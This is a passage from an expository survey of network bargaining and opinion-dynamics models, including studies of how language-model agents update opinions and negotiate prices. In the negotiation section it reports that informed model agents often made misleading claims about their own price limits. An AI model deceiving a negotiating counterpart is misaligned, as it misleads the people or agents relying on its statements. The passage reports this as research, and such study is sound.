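Stability alone would allow agent 2 to earn anything from 1 to 2. Balance requires 1.5. Agent 2 could get 1 from agent 3 and agent 1 has no alternative, so each gains 0.5 over its alternative. We can use the difference between their gains to measure how far the agents are from this solution in any round. If agents 1 and 2 had stopped in round 0 and taken 1 each, agent 1 would have gained 1 and agent 2 nothing, a difference of 1. The difference is 0.5 in round 1 and zero in round 2.

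On a longer line, an alternative deal can help one of its two agents without helping the other. Bayati and colleagues consider four agents in a line, with deals between neighbours worth 8, 6 and 2. The offers stop changing after six updates, and the agents earn 1.5, 6.5, 1 and 1. Agent 2 does well against agent 1 because agent 3 could offer it as much as 5. But agent 3 can't use agent 2 as an alternative when bargaining with agent 4, because agent 2 already earns 6.5 and a deal between agents 2 and 3 is worth only 6.

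People may not reach balanced outcomes. In the three-agent line, the deal-me-out rule gives agents 1 and 2 equal shares, since agent 3's offer of 1 is no better than an equal share. That rule came closest to the deals in the hen experiment. According to Bayati and colleagues, balanced outcomes capture several effects that sociologists have observed in experiments on small networks, though there are competing explanations for the same results.

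### When the offers settle

Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos had already found an efficient way to compute balanced outcomes, but it requires someone who can see the whole network. Kanoria, Bayati and colleagues (2009), in *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks*, wanted a process that the participants could carry out themselves, using only local information, following the same rule throughout, and exchanging messages that mean something to them. An earlier proposal by Azar and co-authors fixed the pairs before dividing the money, so the players could no longer threaten to leave and had lost their bargaining power.

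Under the offer rule above, two runs with different starting estimates never move further apart. When there is a surplus, agent i's offer to agent j equals (wᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ + eⱼᵢ)/2, so if the estimates in the two runs differ by at most δ, the offers also differ by at most δ.

This does not rule out cycles. Suppose four agents form a ring in which every deal is worth 1, and each expects everything from its left-hand neighbour and nothing from its right-hand one. With κ = 1, these expectations reverse every round forever, like the two DeGroot agents who swap positions. As in that case, agents can avoid the cycle by keeping some weight on their old estimates. With κ below 1, the process converges in every network from every starting point. With κ = 0.5, all estimates in the ring are 0.5 after one round and stay there.

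Bayati and colleagues prove that the resting points correspond exactly to the balanced outcomes whenever a stable outcome exists. A triangle where every deal is worth 1 has no stable outcome. Stability would require each pair to earn at least 1 between them, so the three agents would have to earn at least 1.5 in total, but only one pair can trade, so they have only 1 to share. The offers still converge, but every agent gets an offer of 0.5 from both neighbours, and nothing determines who will trade. In general, a stable outcome exists if and only if the agents could not create more total value by making half-deals. The agents in the triangle could create more that way.

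If the largest deal is worth 1, then after t rounds every estimate is within

1/√(πκ(1 − κ)t)

of the best alternative that the current offers imply. With κ = 0.5, about 127 rounds are enough to bring this below 0.1, in a network of any size. Bayati and colleagues regard that as a requirement for realism, because the time it takes to negotiate the price of a house should not depend much on the size of the town.

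Agents can take longer to learn whom to trade with. Let g be the difference in total value between the best set of deals and the next best, with half-deals allowed. The bound on the time until the right pairs emerge grows with n⁴/g², where n is the number of agents, so doubling the number of agents can multiply it by 16. The bound is very loose. For the three-agent line with κ = 0.5, it guarantees the right pair only after about 60,000 rounds, but the pair is clear after three. Kanoria and colleagues proved an earlier bound that grows with n⁷ and applies only if the balanced outcome is unique. Their bound is better for very accurate answers, because it grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, while the general bound grows with its square.

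### Unequal splits

In the longer version of *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2018), each pair may divide its surplus in a fixed unequal ratio, as in the asymmetric Nash solution. In the three-agent line, agent 3's offer still guarantees agent 2 at least 1, so the ratio affects only how agents 1 and 2 divide the remaining 1. If agent 1 receives three quarters of this surplus, it earns 0.75 and agent 2 earns 1.25.

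With unequal splits, the process still converges, and solutions exist in the same networks as before. But offers that have nearly stopped changing are not necessarily close to a balanced outcome, as they are with equal splits. Bayati and colleagues construct markets in which sellers are slightly stronger than buyers and the estimates move by an amount that is exponentially small in the number of agents. Yet however the agents are paired, someone has an offer from outside the pair that beats their partner's by at least 1. Because the offers change so slowly, the market may appear settled for an exponentially long time before the right pairs emerge.

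Another procedure finds approximate solutions efficiently, but it shares a weakness with the one by Azar and co-authors, because it fixes the pairs at the start. Slightly unequal bargaining power may therefore have little effect on the terms of each deal but greatly affect how long the market takes to reach them.

### Agents without strategy

Bayati and colleagues point out that their agents are not strategic. The model does not specify how agent 1 learns what agent 2 could earn elsewhere, and agent 2 has a reason to exaggerate. If agent 2 claims an alternative of 1.5 instead of 1, agent 1 will offer it 1.75 instead of 1.5. Honest reporting was an equilibrium in sequential deliberation on median graphs, but there the fallback was a public decision that both agents could see.

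The model also assumes that agents keep exchanging offers until the right pairs have emerged. Real agents don't know when that will be, and they might settle early because they are impatient or doubt that a better offer will come. Every pair that leaves takes away someone else's alternative. Bayati and colleagues suggest treating the process as a repeated game in which partners can renegotiate, but they leave this as an open problem.

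Stable outcomes always create as much total value as possible, but strategic agents may not reach them. Dilip Abreu and Mihai Manea studied agents who bargain in sequence and leave once they agree. In some networks, every equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current situation wastes some of the value, even when agents are very patient. If behaviour can also depend on what happened earlier, patient agents can get close to the maximum value in every network. These models of strategic agents assume that everyone knows the entire network and everything that has happened in it. Bayati and colleagues think that simple rules may be more realistic. They proved that agents who follow such rules can find a balanced outcome, but not that self-interested agents would follow them.

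### Influencers who compete or bargain

The trading agents negotiate for themselves. Political parties or advertisers may instead compete, or make a deal, over what other people think. Kareeva, Sedakov and Zhen (2023), in *Influence in social networks with stubborn agents*, compare these two possibilities when the audience follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Kareeva, in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics in Scale-Free Networks with Strategic Influence*, sets out the equations. The only change to the rule is that followers also listen to the influencers, so follower j's weighted average becomes

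Σ wⱼₗxₗ(k) + Σ bⱼᵢuᵢ(k),

where uᵢ is influencer i's effort and bⱼᵢ is the follower's trust in that influencer. Each influencer wants opinions near a target of her own. She bears a cost for the squared distance between opinions and her target, and another for the square of her effort.

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how competition differs from bargaining. One follower with susceptibility λ starts at 0 and gives each of two influencers a trust of 0.5. The influencers' targets are −1 and 1. After a single round, the follower ends at x = λ(u₁ + u₂)/2, where u₁ and u₂ are the influencers' efforts. Each influencer's cost is her squared effort plus the squared distance from x to her target. Given the other's effort, she minimizes this cost with an effort of (λ/2)(target − x). The solution is u₁ = −λ/2 and u₂ = λ/2, so the efforts cancel and x = 0. Each influencer's cost is 1 for the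 follower's distance from her target, plus λ²/4 for her cancelled effort.

Now suppose the influencers bargain, and will compete as before if they fail to agree. In the Nash bargaining solution, neither makes any effort. The follower still ends at 0, and each influencer saves λ²/4 compared with competing. This saving grows with the square of the follower's susceptibility, so it is small when the follower is stubborn.

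If both influencers have the target 1, they instead make too little effort, because each relies on the other to do the persuading.

| Susceptibility | Opposed targets: cost to each in equilibrium | Opposed targets: after bargaining | Same target: cost to each in equilibrium | Same target: after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.010 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| 0.5 | 1.063 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.800 |
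| 1 | 1.250 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

With a shared target, bargaining also changes the follower's opinion, from 1/3 to 1/2 at full susceptibility. The gap in cost is largest at a susceptibility of about 0.88 and shrinks slightly above that, because a very susceptible follower is easy to persuade even without coordination. The follower takes no part in the bargain, so the costs do not measure how good the result is for the follower.

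Influencers can lower their costs somewhat even without a binding agreement. Kareeva, Sedakov and Zhen (2024), in *Stackelberg Solutions in an Opinion Dynamics Game with Stubborn Agents*, let one influencer announce her effort before the other chooses. In the example with opposed targets and full susceptibility, the influencer who goes first would reduce her effort from 0.5 to 0.41. Her cost falls from 1.25 to 1.24 and her rival's falls further, to 1.17, but both still do worse than under the bargain.

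Kareeva simulates the competitive game with 100 followers over ten periods. The followers start with random opinions between 0 and 1 and give half of their weight to the influencers, whose targets are 0 and 0.4. As susceptibility rises, final opinions become more alike and move towards 0, the target of influencer 1. Influencer 1's costs fall, while influencer 2's costs are lower at first but eventually become higher. The number of links in the network makes little difference. Kareeva suggests that influencer 1 prevails because followers tend to trust that influencer more.

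The equations suggest another reason: an effort enters the average as if it were an opinion, so an influencer who makes no effort still pulls followers towards 0. If neither influencer made any effort, the average opinion would settle at about 0.33 with a susceptibility of 0.5, and would be practically 0 after ten periods with a susceptibility of 1. Influencer 1 therefore gets much of what she wants without effort, while influencer 2 has to make an effort to keep opinions near 0.4. A run with equal trust, or with the two targets swapped, would show how much trust contributes.

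To calculate the gap for a real audience, a researcher would also need to know how susceptible it is. *Inverse Dynamic Game Model of Opinion Dynamics in a Social Network* (2026) proposes a way to infer susceptibility from observed opinions, assuming that the influencers play the game. People may also choose how susceptible they are. In *Social Power Games for Parallel Friedkin–Johnsen Models*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) give each agent a limited amount of stubbornness to divide among several separate discussions to gain as much influence as possible. An equilibrium exists but may not be unique, so even a full description of such a game may not determine how stubborn people will be.

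### Bargaining power that changes along the way

The models above hold bargaining power fixed, but *Bargaining models in opinion dynamics* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2015) lets it change during the process. An agent's current power helps determine how much it would profit from changing its opinion. The model has two versions, which differ in how agents choose their neighbours. In simulations, both led to consensus in most cases, given "an appropriate environment".

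These simulations show that a group can reach agreement while power changes. The share of runs that end in consensus depends on which environments the modeller tries, so it doesn't measure how often groups would agree in general.

A count of agreements also cannot show what changing power contributes. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1 and together close half the gap between them every round, with the weaker agent moving further. If they are equally strong in every round, they agree on 0.5. If the agent that started at 0 instead has three quarters of the power from the second round on, it makes only a quarter of the joint move in those rounds, and they agree on 0.375. Both runs count as consensus, although the change in power altered the result. A better test would run the same groups with fixed and with changing power, then compare where they end up and how far each outcome is from the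 Nash bargaining solution.

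## Whether language-model agents follow these rules

Language-model agents are programs that write their messages with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers assign each agent a starting opinion, let the agents read one another's messages, and then rerun the discussion with one thing changed, which they cannot do with people. Nobody has written down an update rule for these agents, so researchers have to infer one from how the agents' opinions change.

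### Reading an opinion from a model

Testing an update rule on language-model agents requires turning their messages into numbers. One way is to have another model grade every message. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model score each message as a whole number from −3 (against) to 3 (in favour). On a scale from 0 to 1, these scores are one sixth apart, which is too coarse to register small changes.

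A grader can also make systematic errors. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) compared its grader's labels with one author's for 1,473 messages. On a seven-step scale, the labels matched exactly for 62% of the messages and were within one step of each other for 92.5%. When they differed, the grader usually chose the more extreme label.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) instead measured opinion with stance embeddings in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. A separate program turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar stances get similar lists. A message's score is its similarity to a reference text in favour minus its similarity to one against, so similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 give a score of 0.4. Rewording the reference texts mostly stretched or shrank the scale, so the meaning of a 0.4 depends on their wording.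 On 100 messages about climate change, the scores correlated only moderately with human ratings and were least reliable for sceptical messages.

A third method uses a model's output probabilities instead of the text it generates. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked models for their confidence in a claim as a two-digit percentage and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each possible answer. The opinion is the average of these answers, weighted by probability. This removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, but the average can hide a divided response. A model that is equally likely to answer 20 or 80 gets an opinion of about 0.5, although it would almost never write 50. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not fully provide.

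### The predicted speed but a different destination

Yazici and colleagues had groups of 20 agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each started in favour, neutral or against. In most experiments, the researchers told self-confident agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% and open-minded agents to give theirs 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. The researchers therefore knew the intended weight matrix in advance, which is rarely possible with people.

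The agents usually came close to agreement. The standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083 on the scale from 0 to 1, or half a step on the grader's scale. It was 0.165 when the instructions left out the percentages. Across 110 experiments, the time in which disagreement halved closely matched the theoretical formula based on the second-largest eigenvalue.

The agents' final opinions did not match DeGroot's forecast, which is the influence-weighted average of their initial opinions. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. With two categories, it was right 60% of the time.

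The typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents' starting opinions were random, so the forecast for 20 agents is usually fairly close to 0.5. An error of 0.32 is about what we would see if groups tended to agree near 0.2 or 0.8 instead.

The side the groups ended on depended on the topic. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the groups leaned in favour.

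### A pull towards the model's own opinion

Probine and colleagues add this lean to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

z(t+1) = λₐWz(t) + λ₀z(0) + λ_b b.

Here z(t) is the list of opinions at time t, and b is a single opinion that every agent moves towards. The value of b depends on the language model and the topic, but not on the agent's first opinion. The weights λₐ, λ₀ and λ_b add up to 1. Without the pull towards b, λₐ is the susceptibility.

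The equation shows how a group can converge at roughly the speed its network predicts and still miss the predicted destination. Suppose the agents in the line network have no attachment to their first opinions, but feel a pull of weight 0.1 towards 0.9:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.495 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
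| 2 | 0.434 | 0.536 | 0.637 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.018 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The pull is the same for everyone, so it cancels out of the gap between two agents' opinions. That gap now shrinks to 0.45 of its size each round, only slightly faster than when it shrank to 0.5. But the group's common opinion moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.9 every round. The agents nearly agree by round 5 and then move together toward 0.9, away from DeGroot's forecast of 0.45.

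An even weaker pull would be enough over 80 rounds. With λ₂ = 0.8, a pull of 0.03 would shorten the halving time only from 3.1 to 2.7 rounds, but it would move the group 91% of the way to the model's preferred opinion by round 80. Yazici and colleagues did not fit this equation, but it would explain both of their findings.

Probine and colleagues fitted it to groups of 30 agents who discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. They used three language models with between four and eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each model and topic, they fitted the weights on 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. Adding the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88% for the Llama model, which it helped most, and by 56 to 66% for the Qwen model. It did not improve predictions of how widely opinions were spread. Adding attachment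 to first opinions helped little, and so did giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours, a gradual version of bounded confidence.

Three of the nine fits show how much the weights vary:

| Model and topic | Own current opinion | Neighbours | First opinion | Pull (λ_b) | Preferred opinion (b), from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, climate | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, gun control | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
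| Qwen, vaccines | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

With the Llama weights, a group would settle at 0.60 if all its members started at −0.5 and at 0.66 if they all started at 0.5. The starting opinion hardly matters, even though the instructions repeated each agent's assigned stance every time it posted.

These pulls are far stronger than the one in the Yazici example. With a pull of 0.3, disagreement would halve in less than two time steps in any network, so the network's connectivity could have little effect on speed. Gemini's pull may have been weaker, or the explicit percentages may have made the agents pay more attention to their neighbours. The time steps in the two studies are also not directly comparable.

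Probine and colleagues warn against reading b as the model's actual conviction, because it may also reflect the prompts or the way they measured stances. For example, the embedding program scored an agent's instructions until the agent first posted, and scored its posts after that. If posts tend to get higher scores than instructions with the same stance, opinions will appear to rise even if no agent has changed position.

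### What a group loses beyond what its members lose alone

A group can converge without any influence between its members if every agent moves towards the same opinion on its own. Fadel and colleagues therefore ran each group's agents a second time in isolation, with each agent seeing only its own earlier messages. Each group had 25 agents with assigned roles, such as nurse or shop owner, and ran on one of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds, with opinions evenly balanced between the two sides at the start.

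The variance of the isolated agents' opinions, a measure of how spread out the opinions are, fell by 44%. Nearly all of that drop came between the first two rounds. Part of it may be due to the instructions, which asked agents to match their wording to their assigned stance only in round 1. Variance fell more in connected groups, by an average of 70% to 86% depending on the network. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the connected group ended with less variance than the same agents did in isolation.

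In 53 of the 108 group discussions, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those the whole group ended at the same extreme. The extra loss was therefore not a compromise, since averaging would have brought these balanced groups close to neutral. A fixed pull cannot fully explain the result either, because the isolated agents became milder on average while the connected ones became more extreme. Directional updating might explain it, if an agent treats each message on its own side as a further argument.

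Fadel and colleagues tested three ways of preserving disagreement by changing what agents read or how they answer:

- Private Anchor has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one, and tells it to lean on its own view in public, more so when many neighbours have just moved in the same direction.
- Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate removes names, merges near-duplicate arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite order. It changes its stance only if both answers move the same way, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. If it stays put for too long, it has to respond to a devil's advocate.
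- Role-Grounding Reasoning makes each agent start from a concern specific to its role, and tells it that the number of people who agree is not a reason.

| Condition | Variance after ten rounds (0.573 at the start) | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | 0.324 | – |
| Ordinary group | 0.113 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 3.9 |
| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 4.0 |
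| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 3.6 |

All three delayed the halving by about one round, and none brought the average variance back to that of the isolated agents. The debate method did best, but partly because of how it was set up and tested. The model that graded the stances also helped decide which changes counted, and the researchers chose one of the method's settings using the same discussions. Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting the agents' answers before they read one another's. This would avoid the loss from interaction, but not the loss that occurs even when agents work alone.

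### Updates outside the range

Dhayalkar measured single updates directly. He wrote a first estimate into a model's earlier answer, such as 65% confidence that goldfish have a three-second memory, then showed the model another participant's estimate and asked for a new one. He combined seven first estimates, seven peer estimates, four wordings of the peer's message and 45 claims, some true, some false and some uncertain. With control questions that mentioned no peer, this came to 9,135 exchanges per model, or 73,080 for eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

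Under any averaging rule, the new estimate should lie between the two old ones. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of new estimates fell outside that range. However, models also changed their estimates when they were only asked to reconsider. Between 4% and 38% of estimates left the range in the direction opposite to this drift.

In exchanges where the two estimates were at least 0.3 apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer. Dhayalkar calls this active repulsion and points out that no non-negative influence weight can produce it. But a pull towards the model's own opinion can produce the same movement. Suppose an agent at 0.65 hears from a peer at 0.35, and the model's own opinion is 0.95. With weights of 0.5 on its current estimate, 0.2 on the peer's and 0.3 on the model's own opinion, it moves to

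0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.68.

The agent has moved away from the peer even though the peer's influence weight is positive. To show repulsion, a researcher would have to compare this update with the agent's update when it receives no input from others. Dhayalkar made that comparison for estimates that left the range, but not for moves away from the peer.

Small drifts can add up in a group. Dhayalkar used the measured updates to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. With four of the eight models, the agents ended up confident in false claims, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Model size alone did not explain the difference, since the four included the Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters but not the one with 3 billion.

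Real groups of 12 agents gave similar results. On false claims, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model ended at an average confidence of 0.73 and the Llama model at 0.14. The simulations used only two false claims, so they do not show how often groups would generally accept falsehoods. The peers also gave numbers without reasons, which leaves out most of what happens in a discussion.

### Whether the network matters

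In Dhayalkar's simulations, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the population's final average opinion. In the groups of 12, changing the network shifted the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. This explains the title, *Network Topology Does Not Matter*.

This is compatible with what Yazici and colleagues found, because they tested how the network affects the speed at which agents come together, whereas Dhayalkar tested how it affects where they end up. Even under DeGroot's rule, a connected network affects the final opinion only through the agents' long-run influence, which matters little in a large group unless the influential agents start with unusual opinions. A common pull weakens that effect further, because it gradually erases the agents' initial opinions.

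Stubborn agents also have less influence in such groups than they would under DeGroot's rule. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the simulated agents at a confidence of 0.95. Under DeGroot's rule, they would eventually bring everyone they could reach to 0.95. In the simulations, they moved the final average by at most 0.15 in 30 rounds, but they often prevented agreement. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

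Fadel and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network affects the final spread of opinions. Fully connected groups usually ended with less variance than groups in a small-world network, where most links are local, but the difference was not statistically clear when the researchers used the agents' self-declared stances. The fully connected agents also had four times as many neighbours, so any difference may be due to the number of links rather than their pattern.

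### Larger models

Dhayalkar tested no model above 9 billion parameters. Several studies of larger or more recent models found that the classical rules fit well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeGroot's rule fitted groups of DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly and Mistral Large agents worst. The estimated susceptibility was 0.98 for Mistral Large and 0.82 for GPT-4o mini, so the agents gave little weight to their first opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to early rounds and used it to predict later ones. The rule fitted Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini well and Mistral-3-14B less closely.

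These results do not necessarily contradict those of Yazici and colleagues, who took the weights from the instructions. Researchers who instead estimate the weights from the opinions can choose the values that fit best. A slow pull is also easy to miss in a short discussion, because a pull with a weight of 0.03 would close only about a quarter of the gap in ten rounds.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence of bias in larger models. It stores each agent's opinion as a number, updates it with a Friedkin-Johnsen step, and measures how the opinion changes when a model puts it into words. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini made opinions on both sides sound more extreme, Llama-4-Scout shifted all opinions downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated negative ones.

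When messages were distorted mostly in one direction, groups that only averaged reached a confident but wrong consensus, while groups whose agents held on to their first opinions stayed much closer to the correct result. For example, if every message lowers an opinion by 0.02, the average opinion among pure averagers falls by 0.02 every round, or 0.4 over 20 rounds. If the agents instead have a susceptibility of 0.5, they move halfway back to their first opinions each round, so the total drop never exceeds 0.02.

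Larger models can therefore lean in a particular direction too, although none of these studies repeated Dhayalkar's measurements on them.

### Bargaining between models

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how far language models' deals lie from the Nash bargaining solution. A buyer and a seller, both running on the same model, haggled over goods such as rice or soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Both earned nothing without a deal, so the Nash solution is the price halfway between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum.

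The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of the negotiations in every condition. The table gives the average difference between the price and the Nash solution, as a share of the distance between the two limits. Positive values favour the seller.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.02 | −0.21 | +0.18 | −0.03 |
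| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.06 | −0.21 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

With full information, average prices were close to the Nash solution, although deals that favour the buyer and deals that favour the seller cancel out in the average. When only one side knew both limits, the other side did better. For example, if the limits for a bag of rice are $1 and $2, the Nash price is $1.50, but a Claude Sonnet seller that knew both limits would sell for about $1.29 on average.

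This is the opposite of standard theory's prediction that the informed side takes most of the gain. The uninformed agents did well because they opened with very demanding offers. In about two thirds of negotiations, the other side would have taken a loss by accepting their first price, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. The informed agents often made misleading claims about their own limits, according to another model that graded the conversations, but they made less demanding offers and conceded more. A deal was always possible in this experiment, which made extreme opening offers safer.

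Training for profit pushed prices away from the Nash solution. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model as a buyer, which lowered prices by about 0.45 of the distance between the buyer's and seller's limits when only the buyer knew both. Training it as a seller raised them by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the training method. The second method raised the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the model trained against itself in both roles, prices again favoured the seller and the two sides made fewer deals.

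In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a seller would accept no less than $225,000 and a buyer would pay no more than $235,000. When the two sides could exchange only numbers, the buyers, which were small models from the GPT-4 era, always opened at $225,000. People reliably settled near the midpoint of $230,000, which is the Nash solution if both sides care only about money.

### Delay, patience and vetoes

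The Nash solution ignores how long it takes to reach a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) applies a benchmark that includes delay to 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offers given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other's offers.

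The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. Before counting losses from delay, they achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible gain to this delay, depending on the penalty for waiting. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did.

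Patience had by far the largest effect on how the two sides divided the gain, accounting for 90% of the variation caused by changing the experiment's conditions. This fits the theory that patience is a source of bargaining power in the asymmetric Nash solution. Here, however, a company can choose its agent's patience by changing a number in the instructions.

The division also depended on which company had made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The uneven splits cannot reflect a difference in general ability between buyer and seller. Qwen seems to be weak specifically as a seller, since its strongest model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to models from other companies. An asymmetric Nash solution for these agents would therefore need a separate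 bargaining power for each role.

With three parties, it can be hard to find a deal that everyone would accept. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One proposed a plan, and if any of the three vetoed it, every group got its fallback payoff. Two of the four available plans would have made everyone better off, so a random choice would have picked one of them half the time. The proposer chose one in only 6 of 60 games. When it was also shown how many groups would gain from each plan, it chose one in 31 of 60.

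The voters judged every offer correctly. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. The veto protected each group from harmful offers but could not ensure that the proposer made offers that helped everyone.
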